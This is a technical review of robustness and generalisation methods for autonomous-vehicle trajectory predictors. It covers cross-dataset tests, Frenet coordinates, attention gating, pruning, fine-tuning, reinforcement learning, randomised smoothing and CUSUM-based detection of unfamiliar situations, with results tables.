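EP has two main versions, which differ in how they learn from agents that the benchmark does not score. EP-F uses FMAE's method, and EP-Q combines EP's polynomials with QCNet's method.

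Both versions are less accurate than QCNet on familiar data. On the Argoverse 2 test set, with a 6-second horizon, the minADE over six modes was 0.841 m for EP-Q, 0.801 m for EP-F and 0.643 m for QCNet. But both EP versions are much smaller and faster. EP-Q has about 0.3 million parameters and took 6 milliseconds per scene on a Tesla T4 graphics card, while QCNet has 7.6 million and took 121 milliseconds.

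The ranking changes on unfamiliar data. The table, from Yao's thesis, shows minADE over 4.1 seconds for the most probable path and for the best of six.

| Network | Argoverse 2 to Waymo, one path | Argoverse 2 to Waymo, six paths | Waymo to Argoverse 2, one path | Waymo to Argoverse 2, six paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.315 m | 0.516 m | 1.659 m | 0.678 m |
| FMAE | 1.744 m | 0.718 m | 1.614 m | 0.699 m |
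| EP-F | 1.316 m | 0.608 m | 1.524 m | 0.687 m |
| EP-Q | 1.139 m | 0.530 m | 1.464 m | 0.611 m |

EP-Q predicted the most accurate single path in both directions, with an error 12% to 13% lower than QCNet's. QCNet was slightly more accurate over six paths when both networks were trained on Argoverse 2.

Polynomials help less when the networks train on Waymo and are tested on Argoverse 2. EP-F's single-path error was 25% lower than FMAE's when both trained on Argoverse 2 and were tested on Waymo, but only 6% lower in the reverse direction. Over six paths, its advantage fell from 15% to 2%. EP-Q kept its lead over QCNet, but its error rose by 78% from Waymo to Argoverse 2, compared with a 2% fall in the other direction. Yao suspects that polynomials help most when a network trains on noisy tracks and is tested on clean ones, and Waymo's tracks are cleaner than Argoverse 2's.

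Training on local data still matters more than the model's design. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained EP-Q had a single-path error of 1.464 m, while a QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 had an error of 0.902 m. EP also has no input for barriers, roadworks, turn signals or a pedestrian's posture, so more training would not let it use them.

### Coordinates that follow the lane

Frenet coordinates describe a position by its distance s along a reference line, usually the centre of a lane, and its distance d to the side of that line. Suppose a car follows the reference line at 10 m/s around a bend with a radius of 50 m. After 3 seconds, it is 28.2 m ahead of its starting point and 8.7 m to the side. In Frenet coordinates, it is at s = 30 m and d = 0, the same as a car on a straight road. A constant-velocity prediction is therefore wrong by 8.9 m in ordinary coordinates but exact in Frenet coordinates.

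The network no longer has to learn how cars follow bends of every shape, but it still has to learn when they brake, change lanes or give way. It also needs the curvature as an input, because drivers slow down for tight bends and the coordinates don't show the bends. The coordinates also distort speed. If a car is 3 m outside a reference line with a radius of 15 m, its speed along the line is 15/18, or 83%, of its true speed.

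Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) tested this on Argoverse 1 in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*. They sorted about 245,000 scenes into ten groups, using 21 features such as the lane's change of direction, then trained on seven groups and held out the other three. For each vehicle, their program chooses the centreline that best matches the position and shape of the vehicle's past path. The table shows minADE over six predicted paths and 3 seconds, for familiar roads (unused scenes from the training groups) and unfamiliar ones (the held-out groups).

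| Model | Familiar, original | Unfamiliar, original | Familiar, Frenet | Unfamiliar, Frenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN+map | 0.634 m | 1.969 m | 0.828 m | 0.998 m |
| WIMP | 0.751 m | 0.831 m | 0.760 m | 0.772 m |
| LaneGCN | 0.715 m | 0.765 m | 0.722 m | 0.733 m |
| HiVT | 0.764 m | 0.860 m | 0.776 m | 0.788 m |

Frenet coordinates nearly eliminated the difference in error between familiar and unfamiliar roads for the three neural networks. They also raised the error on familiar roads by 1% to 2%, which Ye and colleagues consider a necessary trade-off. For HiVT, the error rose by 0.011 m on familiar roads and fell by 0.071 m on unfamiliar ones, so the change lowers the average error if more than about 14% of scenes have unfamiliar roads. For NN+map, a simple baseline, the error on familiar roads rose by 31%.

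Frenet coordinates helped LaneGCN least, probably because it already uses the relative positions of lane centrelines. Even without Frenet coordinates, LaneGCN had a lower error on unfamiliar roads than HiVT had with them.

*Stay on Track* (2023) presents a wrapper that converts a predictor's inputs and outputs to Frenet coordinates without changing the network. The paper tests it by bending the road ahead of the vehicle, as Bahari and colleagues did. With two leading predictors, the wrapper cut the off-road rate in these scenes by more than 90% without reducing average accuracy. The test favours this method, because any path with a small lateral offset d stays on the road however sharply the road bends. A low off-road rate also does not show that the predicted speeds are right for the new bend.

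### Where lanes are missing or ignored

Frenet coordinates work well only if the reference line matches the car's route. A car approaching a junction may have the same history whether it will turn or go straight, so a program that picks the line from the history has to guess. If the lane in the example bends but the car continues straight into a side road, a prediction of s = 30 m and d = 0 is 8.9 m off. The network can still predict the correct path with a large d, but then it has to learn the shape of the junction after all. Using a separate reference line for each mode would remove the need to guess.

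A map error has the same effect. If roadworks have moved a lane 2 m to the left, every car that follows the new markings appears to be driving 2 m off centre. A car park may have no reference line, and a pedestrian crossing the street isn't following a lane. An engineer who uses Frenet coordinates therefore also needs a predictor that uses ordinary coordinates for such agents, and a rule for switching to it. The rule could be to switch when an agent's heading differs too much from that of every nearby lane.

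### Limiting attention to relevant agents

Predictors can also memorise patterns in the movements of agents that do not influence the one they are predicting. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which one car follows another to a junction, then turns left while the leading car goes straight on. A network that has learned to copy the leading car's path would predict that the second car also goes straight on.

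Their model, CRiTIC, adds a small network that estimates, for each pair of agents, whether one influences the other. The result is a gate g between 0 (no influence) and 1. Ordinary attention adds up the other agents' vectors v, each multiplied by a weight a. CRiTIC changes the sum to

Σ gⱼ · aⱼ · vⱼ + α · Σ (1 − gⱼ) · aⱼ · εⱼ, summed over all agents j

where ε is random noise and α sets its strength. During training, an agent with a closed gate contributes noise instead of information, so the network gains nothing by attending to it. In use, α is 0 and the agent contributes nothing. A penalty in training keeps most gates closed, since the network could otherwise open them all. LongComp also uses gates, but they mix parts of the network and do not filter agents.

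Ahmadi and colleagues tested CRiTIC by deleting from Waymo scenes the agents that human reviewers had judged irrelevant, a test that Roelofs and colleagues introduced. CRiTIC uses a modified version of the transformer MTR, so MTR is the natural comparison. The table shows minADE for the ego vehicle.

| Model | Clean | After deletion | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m (21.5%) |
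| CRiTIC, 20% of gates open | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m (16.0%) |
| CRiTIC, 4% of gates open | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m (9.9%) |

The paper reports a 54% improvement in robustness, based on the fall from 21.5% to 9.9%. CRiTIC is more stable than MTR, but MTR had the lower error both before and after the deletion, so on this test an engineer who needs accuracy would still choose MTR.

After training, an engineer can adjust how many gates open by changing the threshold. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a model with every gate closed would pass the deletion test perfectly because it would ignore every other road user, including a car about to pull out. They recommend choosing the threshold through a safety analysis, which they leave to others.

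They also trained and tested on different places and kinds of traffic within INTERACTION, a dataset from 11 locations around the world. The gap in ADE between familiar and unfamiliar data was 29% smaller for CRiTIC (0.20 m) than for MTR (0.28 m), mostly because CRiTIC did worse on familiar data (0.19 m compared with 0.14 m). On unfamiliar data, CRiTIC's ADE was only 7% lower (0.39 m compared with 0.42 m), and both models had a final error of 1.07 m.

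### Finding which part earned the gain

A new model usually differs from earlier ones in several ways, so a better score does not show which change was responsible. An ablation study removes or replaces one part at a time, then retrains and retests the model. Hagenus and colleagues recommend ablation studies to find out how each part of a predictor affects its robustness.

The CRiTIC ablation used a setting in which the models predict other agents as well as the ego vehicle.

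| Version | Clean minADE | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Without gating | 0.385 m | 23.6% |
| With gating | 0.391 m | 15.7% |
| With gating and an extra training task | 0.395 m | 15.4% |

In the extra task, the network reconstructs hidden parts of one agent's history from the agents linked to it. Nearly all the gain in stability came from gating, which reduced the change per scene from about 0.091 to 0.061 m. Adding the extra task left the change at 0.061 m but brought the gates closer to the reviewers' labels, raising a score that combines precision and recall from 0.35 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

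The EP experiments are also an ablation, because Yao and colleagues trained each network with and without examples from unscored agents. The table shows how much single-path minADE changed between Argoverse 2 and Waymo for networks trained on Argoverse 2.

| Examples from unscored agents | QCNet | FMAE | EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +63% | +62% | +24% |
| FMAE's method | not tested | +76% | +22% |
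| QCNet's method | +46% | not tested | −2% |

Within a column, the versions of QCNet and FMAE differ only in how they use these examples. EP also did better with QCNet's method, but that version of EP has a different decoder and describes the scene from each agent's own position, so the examples may not explain the whole gain. FMAE's method made little difference to EP. Differences between columns are harder to interpret, because EP's network has fewer parameters and different layers as well as using polynomials. Isolating the effect of polynomials would require training EP's network on ordinary lists of positions.

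Ablations also need to be evaluated on unfamiliar data, because a change that reduces error on familiar data can increase it elsewhere. When Yao and colleagues added mirrored scenes to EP-F's training, its single-path minADE fell from 1.08 to 1.06 m on Argoverse 2 but rose from 1.32 to 1.35 m on Waymo.

### Model size and pre-training

FMAE lost more accuracy than QCNet when moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, although it has a quarter of the parameters. This does not fit the idea that small models generalise better because they have less capacity to memorise, which EP's results might otherwise suggest.

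Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet to 413,000 parameters and FMAE to 313,000, roughly EP's size, and retrained both on Argoverse 2. EP still lost less accuracy on Waymo than either, so its advantage does not come from its smaller size alone.

The shrunken QCNet also had larger errors than EP over six paths on Waymo. The best version of EP had a minFDE of 1.150 m there, compared with 1.016 m for the full QCNet, so shrinking QCNet must have raised its error on unfamiliar data by at least 13%. The shrunken network kept most of the original training settings and may need different ones, but the result gives no reason to expect that simply making a network smaller will improve generalisation. The assumptions built into the design appear to matter more than size.

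Pre-training teaches a network general patterns from data instead of building an assumption into its design. The network first trains on a task that needs no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a scene, and then on prediction. FMAE was designed for pre-training, which reduced its single-path minADE on the Argoverse 2 test set from 1.845 to 1.741 m. However, Yao and colleagues note in their 2025 study that the cross-dataset tests used FMAE without pre-training. Its poor results on Waymo are therefore not evidence against pre-training.

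Yao later combined polynomials with a diffusion model in EP-Diffuser, which generates joint futures for several agents. The thesis reports more plausible traffic scenes and better generalisation from Argoverse 2 to Waymo. Yao chose that direction because it had shown the benefits of polynomials most clearly, so an engineer should also test generalisation from Waymo to Argoverse 2 before relying on the result.

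## Changing a model after it has been trained

A new design means training a new network, so a team that already has a working predictor may prefer to adjust it. The predictor may be too slow for the car's computer or fail at one kind of junction, or the team may have only a few hours of recordings from a new city. Adjusting a model usually takes much less computing time than training one, but it cannot add an input the model lacks, such as turn signals.

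| Change | What it does | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Removes parameters | Speed and memory |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen data | A new city or a known fault |
| Adapters | Add a few parameters and train only those | Several cities with one base model |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards or penalises the paths the model generates | Too many predicted collisions |
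| Smoothing | Combines the outputs for many noisy copies of the input | Small input errors |

In their 2024 survey, Hagenus and colleagues listed no paper that changed a trained predictor to make it more robust. This is partly because they classified further training on altered scenes, such as scenes with bent roads, as training on perturbed data. Researchers have since tested fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and smoothing on models of traffic movement. Pruning, which Hagenus and colleagues proposed in the survey, remains almost untested.

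### Pruning as a sign of generalisation

Most of a network's parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies values as they pass from one layer to the next. Pruning sets some of these weights to zero. Magnitude pruning selects the weights closest to zero, while random pruning selects weights at random. Scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware, so engineers who need a faster network use structured pruning, which removes whole units and all their connections.

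Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much pruning a trained network tolerates. They define prunability as the smallest share a of its weights that a network can keep while

L(Mₐ) ≤ (1 + β) · L(M)

L is the error on the training data, Mₐ is the pruned network, and β is the accepted relative increase in error, set to 0.1, so a training error of 0.50 may rise to 0.55. If a network stays within this limit after losing 80% of its weights, its prunability is 0.2, and lower values are better.

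The idea is that a network needs fewer weights to represent a simple rule than to memorise examples. Kuhn and colleagues support it with an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on new data and the error on training data:

gap ≤ √[(½(1 − α)‖w‖² + ln(m/δ) + ln c) / (2(m − 1))]

In this formula, α is the share of weights that random pruning can remove, c is the number of values of α that the tester tries, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and m is the number of training examples. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ and falls as α rises. For many large networks, it is too high to be informative, so Kuhn and colleagues rely mainly on experiments.

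The study compared 324 image classifiers trained with different settings. The rank correlation between prunability and the generalisation gap was 0.65, which means that the two measures ranked about 82% of pairs of classifiers in the same order. Most of this agreement came from one setting, dropout, which switches off random weights during training so that the network learns to work without them. When only the dropout rate varied, the correlation was 0.70. It was 0.23 when only the depth varied, 0.16 when only the width varied, and close to zero for the other two settings.

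Kuhn and colleagues consider a direct causal link between prunability and generalisation less likely. Their test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the result is weak evidence of how well the networks would generalise to a new city. Even if prunable networks do generalise better, pruning one may not improve its generalisation further.

### Conflicting evidence from image models

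*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruning made image classifiers less robust to changes in the images. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. On images with one kind of grainy noise, the pruned networks were 40% less accurate than unpruned networks, and on images where only the brightness changed, they were 8% less accurate.

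The damage was also uneven across classes. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The images most affected were often hard or faulty. In a sample, people judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images. A pruned predictor might similarly lose accuracy on U-turns or cyclists while its average error hardly changes.

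Quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision, did less harm than pruning. Converting a trained network to 8-bit integers significantly affected 119 classes, compared with 637 after 90% pruning.

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of pruning on robustness depends on the method. They used six methods to remove 50% to 95% of the weights from five network designs, then tested the results on images with 15 kinds of corruption. Robustness fell when they pruned gradually during training, as Hooker and colleagues had done, or when they pruned once at the end and then fine-tuned.

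The other four methods improved robustness. Two alternate between pruning and full training, restarting the training schedule from an early point after each round of pruning. One of these two also resets the remaining weights to their early values. The other two methods search an untrained network for a useful subset of its random weights.

These results are discouraging for a team with a finished predictor. Pruning once and then fine-tuning takes little work, but it made the image models less robust. The methods that helped take about as much work as training a new network, or more. They also seem to require a network with far more weights than its task needs, and trajectory predictors are small.

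Pruned networks may also be easier to attack. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, trace this to how strongly each layer amplifies changes in different directions. Suppose a layer has four directions whose squared amplification factors add up to 1. If the factors are equal, each is 0.5. If one factor is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, an engineer can remove the three weak directions with little loss, but an attack along the strong one has almost twice the effect it would have if the factors were equal. In their experiments on image models, this weakness persisted even after adversarial training. A network that is easy to compress may therefore do well on ordinary new data but badly under attack.

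*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) calls the evidence on pruned networks mixed. It also warns that an overall score for the quality of a model's probabilities can hide changes near a cut-off that the wider system uses. Suppose a planner ignores any mode with a probability below 5%. If pruning lowers the probability that a parked car will pull out from 6% to 4%, the overall score hardly changes, but the planner stops allowing for the car pulling out.

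### Compressed driving models

No published study appears to have tested whether pruning makes a vehicle trajectory predictor more robust. The closest work compresses models to save memory or time.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, compressed a small network that steers a simulated robot car. The network failed all five driving tasks after structured pruning cut it from 73,986 to 6,210 parameters. They then used distillation, training the pruned network to imitate the original. This restored all five skills when the training examples covered all five tasks, but only some when the examples came from a limited set.

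After conversion to 8-bit integers, the repaired network again failed some tasks in which the car has to stop and then continue. The unpruned network passed all five tasks after the same conversion, so two changes that look harmless separately can cause failures when combined. The network's steering and speed commands could stay close to the original's even as its driving got worse.

*BitTP* (2026) quantises a language model that predicts pedestrians' paths as text. Lowering the precision of the weights left the paths plausible, but lowering the precision of the values passed between layers caused repeated phrases or very long outputs that never became a valid path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) prunes a driving model with 10 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as a typical trajectory predictor. It scores each unit by its effect on both the model's reasoning and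 its planned path, because a unit that matters little for one may matter for the other.

### Fine-tuning for a new place

Fine-tuning continues training on new data, usually with smaller steps so that the model keeps most of what it has learned. *STEP* tests this with four predictors trained on Argoverse 2 and then fine-tuned on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts. Fine-tuning used a twentieth as many passes through the rounD data as training a model only on rounD, and its steps were 0.4 times as large. The table shows minADE over six predicted paths on rounD.

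| Model | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then tuned | rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 m | 1.82 m | 1.74 m |
| FJMP | 5.81 m | 2.61 m | 2.02 m |
| AutoBot | 5.00 m | 1.88 m | 1.65 m |
| Wayformer | 3.21 m | 1.27 m | 1.36 m |

Tuning reduced the error by 41% to 63% and closed at least 84% of the gap to a model trained only on rounD. The tuned Wayformer did slightly better than its rounD-only version, but that difference may be due to chance, because scores varied considerably when the researchers retrained the models on different splits of Argoverse 2, although Wayformer's varied least.

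The results do not show how much local data a team needs. *STEP* says in one place that the tuning used rounD and in another that it used a small subset. If the tuned models were trained on all the same scenes as the rounD-only models, the experiment shows that tuning saves computing time, but not that it reduces the data a team must collect. The time saved also doesn't account for the original training on Argoverse 2, which a team can skip only if it already has the model.

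### Adapters and forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on the data it was originally trained on. Each training step changes the weights to reduce error on the new data, even if this increases error on the original data. *STEP* reports results for the tuned models only on rounD, so it does not show how much accuracy they lost on Argoverse 2.

Tuning a model for one kind of location can raise its average error even if the model gets only slightly worse elsewhere. Tuning reduced Wayformer's error at the roundabouts by 1.94 m. If 1% of a car's predictions are made at such roundabouts, an increase of about 0.02 m everywhere else would leave the average error unchanged (0.01 · 1.94 / 0.99).

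One way to keep a model accurate on familiar roads while fine-tuning it on new ones is to mix old examples into the new data. Bahari and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned LaneGCN on bent roads, and the model remained accurate on ordinary roads.

Low-rank adapters leave the original weights alone. If W is a layer's table of weights, the adapted layer uses

W + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, and training changes only these. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, W has 16,384 weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have 1,024, or 6% as many. With so few adjustable numbers, the model has less room to memorise a small set of local recordings.

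In *Motion Style Transfer* (2022), Kothari and colleagues proposed using low-rank adapters to adjust trajectory predictors to new types of agents and scenes. Their design treats the scene and the agent's history separately, so a team can adapt the part of the network that processes the road without changing the part that processes movement.

A team can train one adapter per city and switch it off when the car leaves that city. The model then makes exactly the same predictions as it did before the adapter was trained, so the adapter cannot cause forgetting elsewhere. Within the city, the adapted model can still get worse at situations missing from the local recordings.

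### Reinforcement learning against collisions

Fine-tuning needs recordings of the right behaviour, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for what the model does. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a model that generates the movement of all agents step by step. The model produces 32 possible 8-second futures for each Waymo scene.

Supervised tuning trained the model further on the recorded movement from scenes where its own predicted futures contained collisions. Reinforcement learning had the model generate futures and adjusted it to make those with higher rewards more likely. REINFORCE is the basic version of this method. A2C adds a second network that estimates the expected reward, which makes the training signal less erratic.

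GRPO compares the futures within a group. If R is the reward for one future, its advantage is

(R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose three of four futures avoid a collision and receive a reward of 1, while the fourth receives 0. Each safe future has an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73, so training makes the collision less likely. GRPO also penalises the model for moving far from the probabilities it had before tuning.

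| Method | Collision rate | Off-road rate | ADE, all futures | minADE, best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.124 | 0.153 | 2.82 m | 1.32 m |
| Supervised tuning | 0.123 | 0.152 | 2.84 m | 1.33 m |
| REINFORCE | 0.087 | 0.113 | 2.85 m | 2.12 m |
| A2C | 0.075 | 0.107 | 2.77 m | 2.01 m |
| GRPO | 0.093 | 0.120 | 2.59 m | 1.46 m |

Supervised tuning barely changed anything. Wang and colleagues blame the small number of dangerous scenes and the limits of imitation.

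REINFORCE and A2C cut collisions by 30% and 40%, but made the behaviour too cautious. Without a limit on how far the model could move from its original probabilities, training kept strengthening the cautious futures it already generated and suppressed the rest. The errors in the table fit this explanation. With REINFORCE, the average future was about as accurate as before, but the best of the 32 was 61% worse because the futures had become too similar to cover what the agents actually did. GRPO cut collisions by 25% and kept more variety, although its minADE was 11% higher than before tuning.

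GRPO also had the highest realism score, 0.728, compared with 0.724 before tuning and 0.694 for REINFORCE. The score somewhat understates how realistic the safer methods are, because in about 6% of the scenes that Wang and colleagues reviewed, noise in the recording makes a car appear to hit the edge of the road, and a model loses points for avoiding the edge.

Caution is more useful in a planner than in a predictor. A predictor rewarded for avoiding collisions may learn that other drivers always brake in time, and the ego vehicle then gets no warning about a driver who doesn't. *UniMotion* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for simulation, prediction and planning, and tunes a separate copy for each. It uses reinforcement learning only for the simulation copy, together with a training signal that keeps the generated movement close to the recording. It tunes the prediction copy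 only on recorded futures.

A team can also filter a model's outputs without changing its weights. When Wang and colleagues generated more possible futures and kept the safest, the off-road rate fell from 0.153 to 0.052 and the collision rate from 0.124 to 0.115. However, the time per scene rose from 0.69 to 7.62 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which is far too slow for a moving car.

### Smoothing with a guarantee

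TrajRS, the randomised smoothing method by Zhang and colleagues, leaves the predictor unchanged and calculates how large a change to the input the smoothed predictor can withstand.

1. Make n copies of the observed histories and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
2. Run the predictor on each copy and sort all the resulting paths into 20 groups. The most central path of each group becomes one of the final predictions.
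3. Count the copies for which the closest of the 20 paths is within a distance s of the true future.
4. From this count, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy passes, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.4 m and p = 97.7%, the radius is 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 m.

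The method guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies would still pass after any change of total size R or less, whether the change is an attack or a random error. This guarantee does not directly cover the combined paths from the second step, which the method checks only on the original input. The calculation also needs the true future path, so testers can certify predictions on recorded scenes but not while the car is driving.

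The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies pass, p is only 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the real movement.

Zhang and colleagues tested four predictors on pedestrians. In one scene, they applied a stricter version that requires nearly all of a predictor's possible paths to stay within s. They used σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 copies for this test. The table shows the certified radius.

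| Predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

The value of 0.73 m is about the maximum possible with 1,000 copies, so the radius for Trajectron++ and MID might have been larger with more copies. The radius limits the combined change to everyone's past positions. If all 48 positions (eight for each of six people) move by the same distance, each can move only 11 cm (0.73/√48). The camera-based trackers that Xu and colleagues tested on vehicles had average errors of 55 to 64 cm.

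The limits on the prediction error are also loose. If a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s throughout the 4.8 seconds that the predictions cover, and the predictor outputs a stationary path, its ADE is about 3.6 m. A guarantee with s = 4 m therefore doesn't prevent the predictor from predicting that a crossing pedestrian will stand still.

Smoothing made some predictors more accurate and others less. In a larger test with σ = 1 m, the ADE for the best of 20 paths fell from 0.29 to 0.26 m for Trajectron++ and from 0.27 to 0.21 m for MID, but rose from 0.28 to 0.41 m for AgentFormer and from 0.21 to 0.59 m for MemoNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not decline severely, but MemoNet's error nearly tripled. Smoothing also hurt Trajectron++ on vehicles, more than doubling its error in the 2026 tests by Schumann and colleagues.

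The larger test used 10,000 noisy copies of each input. QCNet needs 36 milliseconds for one scene, so running the copies one after another would take six minutes. A car could smooth its predictions with far fewer copies, but the certified radius would be smaller. TrajRS is therefore mainly a way to test a smoothed predictor before release. Nobody has yet shown how large its certified radii would be for vehicles.

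### Repeating every earlier test

After any of these changes, a team has to repeat every test the original model passed, because fixing one fault can make the model worse at something unrelated. In the *STEP* experiment, tuning cut ADAPT's path error on the roundabouts by 41%, but its calibration error for predictions of which car would go first rose from 0.42 to 0.50. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen.

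The table shows the same four models' minADE on rounD after an attack that moved input positions by at most 0.25 m. The attack was designed for a Wayformer trained only on rounD.

| Model | Attacked, before tuning | Attacked, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.14 m | 1.83 m |
| FJMP | 6.53 m | 12.04 m |
| AutoBot | 9.27 m | 12.27 m |
| Wayformer | 8.25 m | 9.35 m |

Tuning reduced all four models' errors on clean data but increased three models' errors under attack, a problem that checking only the clean error would miss. Some of the error under attack may come from how the software processes all perturbed tracks, rather than from the attack itself. For these three models, the errors hardly changed when the perturbation limit rose from 0.25 to 1 m or when the attack targeted a different predictor, whereas a real worst-case search should cause larger errors at a higher limit. Sending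 unchanged tracks through the same steps would show whether the processing contributes to the error.

Comparing the old and new models can find problems that no existing test covers. Hooker and colleagues used disagreement between pruned and unpruned networks to find the images most affected by pruning, a method that requires no correct labels. A tester can do the same for a trajectory predictor by running both versions on a large collection of drives, ranking the scenes by the distance between the two predictions, and examining those where the predictions differ most.

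The tests also have to cover the exact version that will run in the car. Irfan and colleagues' network passed all five tasks after distillation but failed some of them after conversion to 8-bit integers.

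## Detecting unfamiliar situations and adapting while driving

A predictor that passes every test before release will still meet situations that nobody thought to test. Snow can hide the lane markings, roadworks can change how drivers use a junction, and a sensor can slowly go out of alignment. Developers cannot record a change before it happens, so the car has to detect it while driving. The predictor's own output may not show that anything is wrong. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that predicted paths can still look plausible, and the reported uncertainty can stay low, while accuracy collapses.

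Prediction has an advantage here over most uses of machine learning because the car can observe the correct outcome for nearly every prediction, without human labelling. If it predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds, it can measure the cyclist's actual position three seconds later.

The car can score a prediction only after observing the path the agent actually took. At 15 m/s, it travels 90 m before it can score a complete 6-second prediction. Scoring only the first second of each prediction gives an earlier but weaker signal. The observed paths also come from the car's own tracker, so a tracking fault can look like a prediction error, and when an agent disappears behind a lorry, there is no observed path to compare with the prediction.

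### Adding up the excess error

A run of fairly large prediction errors is better evidence of an unfamiliar situation than a single large error, which is weak evidence because any driver can do something unexpected. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control, adds up this evidence over time. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applied it to trajectory prediction.

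Write e(t) for the prediction error at step t, f for the distribution of errors in familiar situations and g for their distribution in unfamiliar ones. The monitor starts at S(0) = 0 and calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[g(e(t)) / f(e(t))])

The logarithm is positive if the error is more typical of unfamiliar situations, and negative otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long run of familiar situations doesn't delay a later alarm.

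Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and a mean of 1 m in familiar situations and 2 m in unfamiliar ones. The logarithm is then 4 · (e − 1.5), so only errors above 1.5 m increase the sum. In the following run, the situation changes at step 5.

| Step | Error | Added | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 m | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.1 m | −1.6 | 0 |
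| 4 | 0.9 m | −2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.9 m | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.4 m | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2.3 m | +3.2 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2.1 m | +2.4 | 6.8 |

The alarm comes at step 8 with b = 5 and at step 7 with b = 4, but b = 1 would cause a false alarm at step 2.

After the change, the sum grows by an average of 2 per step, so the detection delay is roughly b/2 steps. If the errors are independent, the average time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ steps. Raising b from 5 to 10 therefore doubles the delay from about 2.5 to 5 steps, but raises the minimum average time to a false alarm from about 148 to 22,000 steps, or from about 15 seconds to 37 minutes at ten steps a second.

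Real errors are not independent, because two predictions made a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same future. One surprising manoeuvre therefore increases the error of many predictions in a row. The formula then underestimates how often false alarms occur, so an engineer should set b using recorded drives.

### Easy and hard traffic

A model's prediction errors in familiar situations rarely follow one distribution for a whole drive. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a trip from a busy city centre to the airport. Errors are large among pedestrians and stop-and-go traffic, then fall on the motorway. Using one error threshold for the whole trip would therefore cause false alarms in the city if it were set for the motorway, or miss problems on the motorway if it were set for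 the city.

Two older predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, were tested on US motorways (the NGSIM dataset) and city streets (nuScenes and ApolloScape). In every case, their errors fell into a low group, produced by steady traffic, and a high group, produced by dense traffic, hidden agents and abrupt manoeuvres. The high group's share ranged from 6% for GRIP++ on the motorways to 42% for FQA on ApolloScape. The number of agents and their speeds did not reliably indicate a switch between groups.

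The Mode-Aware CUSUM monitor assigns each new prediction error to the group it more likely belongs to, compares it with that group's usual errors, and adds the result to the group's running sum. Each group has a separate threshold, which adjusts to the spread of the group's 50 most recent errors.

Researchers usually judge such monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary CUSUM monitor reached 0.87 for GRIP++ and 0.89 for FQA, and Mode-Aware CUSUM reached 0.93 and 0.95. In simulated error sequences that switched between the groups much as real traffic does, it cut the detection delay by 40%, from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. When the group never changed, it cut the delay by only 4%. It took 5.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble of predictors.

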